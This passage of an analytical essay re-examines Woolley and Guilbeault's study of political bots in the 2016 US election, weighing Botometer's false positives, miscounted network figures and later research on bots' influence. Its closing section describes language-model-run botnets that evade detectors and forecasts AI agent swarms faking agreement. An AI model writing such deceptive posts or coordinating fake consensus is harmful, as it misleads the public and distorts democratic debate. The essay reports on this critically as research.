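For the chapter in *Computational Propaganda*, Woolley and Guilbeault redid most of the analysis with about 4 million tweets and 775,871 users. They raised the cut-off to 0.7 so that fewer humans would be wrongly classed as bots. This reduced the bots from 11 percent of the scored accounts to 3 percent of the sample, or 25,169 accounts. They also removed links between bots before calculating the k-cores, so bots could no longer enter the core through their links to one another.

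Over three-quarters of the bots in the new network were in cores of 10 or higher, but this figure isn't comparable with the earlier figure of a third. Woolley and Guilbeault write that they still based links on mutual retweets. A mutual link takes two retweets, so the 1,991,748 retweets could have produced at most about a million links, but they report 1,966,158. They probably linked any two accounts if either had retweeted the other, which makes high cores much easier to reach.

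Other new figures are also wrong or doubtful. Removing the links between bots supposedly eliminated 529 bots from the network but only 194 accounts in total. The 750,702 "people" in the k-core chart are all the users except the 25,169 bots. They therefore include accounts that BotOrNot could not score, even though Woolley and Guilbeault warn that deleted accounts are especially likely to be bots.

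Woolley and Guilbeault left some of the old results beside the new ones. They report 204 bots with above-average betweenness in one paragraph and 213 in the next. They also describe a network of 81,935 people and 1,572 bots, then one of 15,904 humans and 695 bots, as if both came from the same data. They dropped the botnet sizes and transitivity scores without explanation, but kept the conclusion that bots did more to spread Trump's hashtags than Clinton's. They still do not give the share of humans with above-average betweenness.

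### From position to influence

Retweets of bots by humans are the study's best evidence that bots affected the flow of information. People who retweeted a bot had presumably seen its post, and they passed it on to their followers. But retweet data do not record who else saw the post, or what those people would have seen without the bot. If a bot repeats Trump's words to people who already follow him, it adds little. Retweets are also poor evidence of persuasion. Anyone who retweeted an account called @Bikers4Trump in the week of the election was probably already a Trump supporter.

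Woolley and Guilbeault are careful about this distinction when they report their results, but less so in the discussion that follows. They write that the k-core results show bots "had the capacity to influence political discourse over Twitter", and that bots with high betweenness were "potentially necessary" for exposing users to tweets. In the discussion, they write that bots "played a powerful role in determining the flow of information among users", and that support from bots enabled Trump "to more effectively set the agenda". They add no measurements between the two passages that would justify the stronger wording.

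## Later tests of the bot counts and of bots' influence

Woolley and Guilbeault's network results all depend on BotOrNot having labeled accounts correctly. Its developers later renamed it Botometer, and so many researchers relied on it that others began to study its errors. The main critiques show how the tool tends to mislabel accounts, but they did not re-examine the 15,805 accounts that Woolley and Guilbeault classed as bots, so the number of wrong labels in the working paper is unknown.

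### Why rare bots produce false alarms

A bot-detection tool that is usually right can still flag more humans than bots when bots are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and a tool catches 90 percent of bots but also flags 9 percent of humans. It will flag 18 bots and about 88 humans, or 106 accounts in all. More than four in five of those are false positives, humans wrongly classed as bots. A researcher who trusted the list would report that nearly 11 percent of the accounts were bots, when only 2 percent were. If half of the 1,000 accounts were bots, the same tool would flag 450 bots and only 45 humans.

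These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true share of bots among the election accounts. But a result of 10 percent, like the working paper's, is possible even if far fewer of the accounts are bots.

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer by scoring 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. The humans included members of the US Congress and the German parliament. Many of the bots described themselves as bots, so a person could have quickly told most of the bots and humans apart. Botometer scored a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen human about 85 percent of the time.

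They then reweighted the sample so that 15 percent of the accounts were bots, the share Botometer's developers had estimated for Twitter as a whole. At a cut-off of 0.76, stricter than the 0.5 Woolley and Guilbeault used, Botometer missed about 80 percent of the bots, and 41 percent of the accounts it flagged were human. By those figures, it flagged only about 2.5 percent of the humans. A lower cut-off catches more bots but also flags more people.

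The scores also changed over time, with 27 percent of the newly collected bots scoring above 0.76 on some days and below it on others during the three months. A study can't detect these changes if it scores each account only once.

### Checking flagged accounts by hand

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) judge Botometer much more harshly in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*. In April 2018 they ran the tool on the members of Congress who were on Twitter, and with a cut-off of 0.5 it classed 47 percent of them as bots. By May 2019 the figure had fallen to 0.4 percent. They suspect that the developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. If so, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's good results for Congress that spring may overstate the tool's accuracy. In May 2019 it still misclassified 12 percent of Nobel laureates and about 18 percent of Reuters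 journalists as bots, and it classed 61 percent of the bots in one public collection as human.

Gallwitz and Kreil also examined accounts that Botometer had flagged in ordinary use, because tests on famous people don't reveal much about a typical flagged account. An earlier study had found that bots made up 9.9 percent of the followers of German political parties during the 2017 election. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the exercise in 2019 with the same cut-off, they got 51.8 percent. They inspected 109 of the flagged accounts and found no bots. Over a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once, and a single tweet was enough to give a new account a score close to the maximum.

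A vaccine study by Adam Dunn and colleagues offers a closer comparison to people who tweeted about an election than dormant followers do, because it also began with tweets on a particular subject and used the 0.5 cut-off. It had flagged nearly 198,000 accounts, and Dunn's team shared the list. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled every 1,500th account, 132 in all. Eleven no longer existed, and they judged 116 of the remaining 121 to be human-operated with no sign of automation. These included the accounts of a pediatrician in California and a trauma surgeon. Two were listed after retweeting an appeal for a dog that needed a blood donor. The remaining five of the 121 used some automation, but none spread criticism of vaccines. Even if all 11 deleted accounts had been bots, 88 percent of the sample would have been human.

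That share cannot be applied directly to the 2016 election, which probably attracted more political automation than vaccines did. But the same tool with the same cut-off probably made more than a few mistakes there too.

Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that counting bots in this way is circular, because researchers who expect more bots will choose a lower cut-off, which produces a higher count. The share of bots that Woolley and Guilbeault found fell sharply when they raised the cut-off for the 2018 chapter, although the set of tweets had also changed.

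Gallwitz and Kreil overreach when they write that they have yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. They looked mainly among accounts that Botometer had flagged, and Botometer missed many bots in their own tests. Woolley had found people who said they built political bots, and he traced one network to its owner without using Botometer.

### The reply from bot researchers

Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) defended the field in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, which they revised in 2025. Two of the six, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, had helped develop Botometer. The group objected that public figures are unrepresentative, since social media teams often run their accounts. They also accused Gallwitz and Kreil of changing their labels as they went along, for example by labelling accounts human even though they automatically posted news headlines.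 Gallwitz and Kreil had also condemned the whole field after testing only one detector, although other detectors look for groups of accounts that act in coordination.

The last objection is right, but it doesn't help Woolley and Guilbeault, who used only that detector. The objection about public figures is fair for the Congress test but doesn't apply to the vaccine sample, which was drawn from all the accounts the tool had flagged.

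In the dispute over labels, Cresci and colleagues define a social bot as any account that is wholly or partly automated. By that definition, a newspaper's automatic feed is a bot, and Botometer is right to flag it. Woolley and Guilbeault were counting a narrower category, so the broader definition makes Botometer look more accurate but makes its output less useful as a count of political bots.

The two sides are closer on practice than their tone suggests. Cresci and colleagues write that bot detection is nowhere near solved and advise researchers to try several cut-offs and check a sample of the labels by hand. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser give similar advice about checking. Woolley and Guilbeault do not report checking BotOrNot's labels by hand, although Woolley had spent months looking at suspicious accounts and was well placed to do so.

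Cresci and colleagues also point out that platforms have removed accounts that researchers identified as malicious bots, and that in other cases a platform's own removals matched the researchers' findings. Detection can evidently work when someone investigates a particular network, but these cases don't show that running a general tool over 157,504 accounts produces an accurate total.

### Who ran the named accounts

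Woolley and Guilbeault wrote that four of the five most retweeted bots had openly pro-Trump names: @TeamTrump, @Miami4Trump, @Bikers4Trump and @RedNationRising. @TeamTrump was almost certainly the Trump campaign's official account.

BuzzFeed News' *These Are All The Accounts Donald Trump Retweeted During The Campaign* (2016) lists an account called "Official Team Trump", which had about 373,000 followers and a profile welcoming readers to the official #TeamTrump account. Trump had retweeted it 18 times, more than any account except Dan Scavino's. The list gives display names without handles, but DW's *Twitter permanently bans Trump account* (2021) describes @TeamTrump as the campaign account.

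This mistake is embarrassing because Woolley and Guilbeault had warned in their methods section that BotOrNot often classed organizations' accounts, such as @BarackObama, as bots. An account that speaks openly for a campaign doesn't pose as an ordinary person, so it isn't a political bot by their definition, however much software its staff used. People who retweeted it were passing on a message the Trump campaign had sent under its own name, which is ordinary campaigning and shouldn't count as evidence that bots won attention from humans.

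Woolley and Guilbeault give no evidence about who ran the other three accounts. Names like @Bikers4Trump suggest they belonged to supporters' groups, and people, software or both could have run them.

Organized supporters could also have looked like bots. According to BuzzFeed News' *Never Mind The Russians, Meet The Bot King Who Helps Trump Win Twitter*, the pro-Trump organizer MicroChip had 15 private "retweet groups" by September 2016. He insisted that all the members were real people with real accounts. He added some automation, including a service on which users earned points by retweeting others and used them to promote their own posts. His claim is weak evidence on its own. But groups like these could produce the dense mutual retweeting that Woolley and Guilbeault took for a botnet, and they would create a false impression of popularity even if every member were a real person.

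Guilbeault later addressed the problem of definition with Robert Gorwa in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2020). They argued that researchers and policymakers used "bot" for very different things, including web crawlers, chatbots, spam accounts, automated accounts that pose as people, and fake accounts that people run by hand. They proposed a typology that separates how an account works from what its owner uses it for. A BotOrNot score is at best evidence about how an account works, and the working paper also needed evidence about what the account was used for.

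### How visible bots were

Even if every bot were labeled correctly, the labels would not show how much attention bots received compared with other accounts. González-Bailón and De Domenico studied this in two European conflicts, the Yellow Vest protests in France in 2018 and the Catalan independence referendum in 2017. They collected tweets from about 880,000 users for the protests and 630,000 for the referendum. They separated unverified bots from accounts that behaved like bots but Twitter had verified as authentic and of public interest. These verified accounts, mostly news organizations, journalists and public figures, made up less than 1 percent of users.

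Verified accounts kept their large lead in retweets after the researchers allowed for differences in followers and activity, while unverified bots were only slightly more central than ordinary humans. The bots retweeted others often but were retweeted less often themselves. Mutual retweets were rare and mostly between humans, so if the bots were retweeting people to gain attention through retweets in return, it didn't work.

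The comparison weakens Woolley and Guilbeault's claim that bots had a "powerful role" in determining the flow of information, because they did not separate verified accounts from the rest. In an analysis like theirs, an official campaign account could produce much of the influence that appears to come from bots. But the European study also has a detection problem. It classed about four in ten users as unverified bots, which seems implausibly high given Gallwitz and Kreil's results. If many of these users were active humans, the average may overstate or understate how visible the real bots were.

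González-Bailón and De Domenico add that bots might be more effective at hijacking hashtags or manipulating a platform's rankings, but they did not test this. Some of the bot builders Woolley met were trying to use bots in these ways.

Research is also divided on whether bots play a prominent part in spreading false news. Cresci and colleagues cite studies on both sides and say there is still no conclusive evidence on how effectively bots influence people.

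### Whether exposure changed opinions

Woolley told Frontline that the worry had been about changes in public opinion, not necessarily in votes. Gregory Eady, Tom Paskhalis and colleagues tested for both in a 2023 *Nature Communications* paper, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election*. The Internet Research Agency was a Russian company whose employees posed as Americans online, so human trolls, not bots, ran many of its accounts.

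Eady and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the campaign and identified which Russian posts could have appeared in their feeds. In the last month before the election, respondents were potentially exposed to about four such posts a day on average, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

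This study is the best evidence available on what covert accounts did to American opinion in 2016, and it counts against large direct effects. But the most heavily exposed one percent of the sample is about 15 people, too few to show much about such users. The researchers could also tell only what appeared in users' feeds, not what they read.

An earlier study by Christopher Bail and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result. They followed 1,239 Republican and Democratic Twitter users in late 2017 and found no substantial change in six measures of political attitudes and behavior among those who had interacted with the Russian accounts.

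Neither study tests the indirect influence that Woolley and Guilbeault proposed. If bots inflated Trump's numbers and reporters then wrote about his popularity, the effect would have reached people who never saw a bot's post, including people who did not use Twitter. Comparing more and less exposed Twitter users would not detect this effect. Nobody has shown that it was large, but these results do not rule that out.

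### Whether visible popularity changes judgment

Randomized experiments offer better evidence for the bandwagon step than anything in the working paper. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments on a news site a single fake up-vote or down-vote. A fake up-vote made the next viewer 32 percent more likely to vote the comment up and raised final ratings by 25 percent on average. The effect appeared for comments on politics but not on every subject. Fake down-votes had no lasting effect, because other users corrected them.

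A fake up-vote is very much like a bot's "like", so the experiment shows that a small amount of false approval can attract real approval. But the approval it measured was a click on a stranger's comment, which takes almost no effort and didn't require readers to change an earlier opinion of the comment.

Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested a larger deception in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). They set up an online music market with 12,207 participants and songs by unknown bands, and inverted the download counts so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered, and people downloaded fewer songs overall, perhaps because the rankings led them to music they did not like.

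These results suggest that false popularity works best when people know little about what they are judging. If so, bots are more likely to help an obscure hashtag or a little-known candidate in a local race than Trump or Clinton, about whom most Americans already had firm views. The experiment gives some evidence for the bandwagon effect, but because it used unknown songs, it can't show how many people, if any, retweet counts won over in a presidential election.

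### Accounts run by language models

In 2016, repeated wording often identified accounts as bots, as with those that attacked Cruz. A bot operator can use a language model to word the same opinion differently for each account, which removes this clue.

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes an early network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts, many of them promoting suspicious websites and cryptocurrency. Yang and Menczer found the network only because some accounts had carelessly posted ChatGPT's standard refusals, which were labeled as coming from an AI. More careful operators would not have left that trace, and Cresci and colleagues write that AI-powered bots evade current detectors.

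Researchers also have less data since X ended their free API access in 2023, so repeating the 2017 study would now be much harder. European law requires large platforms to share some data, but Cresci and colleagues describe the resulting programs as far more limited than the old access. They note that bot operators don't need the API, since they can manage accounts directly with disposable or virtual phone numbers.

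In 2017, Woolley and Guilbeault argued that propaganda had been democratized but conceded that skills and money still mattered. Woolley argues in his 2023 book, according to its catalogue summary, that nearly anyone can now launch a fairly sophisticated campaign. Language models make this more plausible because they can write both the posts and much of the code, but an operator still has to obtain the accounts and keep the platform from deleting them.

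Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues warn in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025) that groups of AI agents could coordinate with one another, adapt to the people they talk to, and fake agreement across whole communities. Their paper is mainly a forecast and does not measure how often this happens or how many people it persuades.

Faking followers and likes requires no writing, so language models add little to the simplest kind of false popularity that Woolley and Guilbeault described, but they make more difference in conversation. Walter's bots could argue with strangers on his behalf in 2016. A language model can keep up many such arguments at once, in styles varied enough to seem like the writing of many different people.
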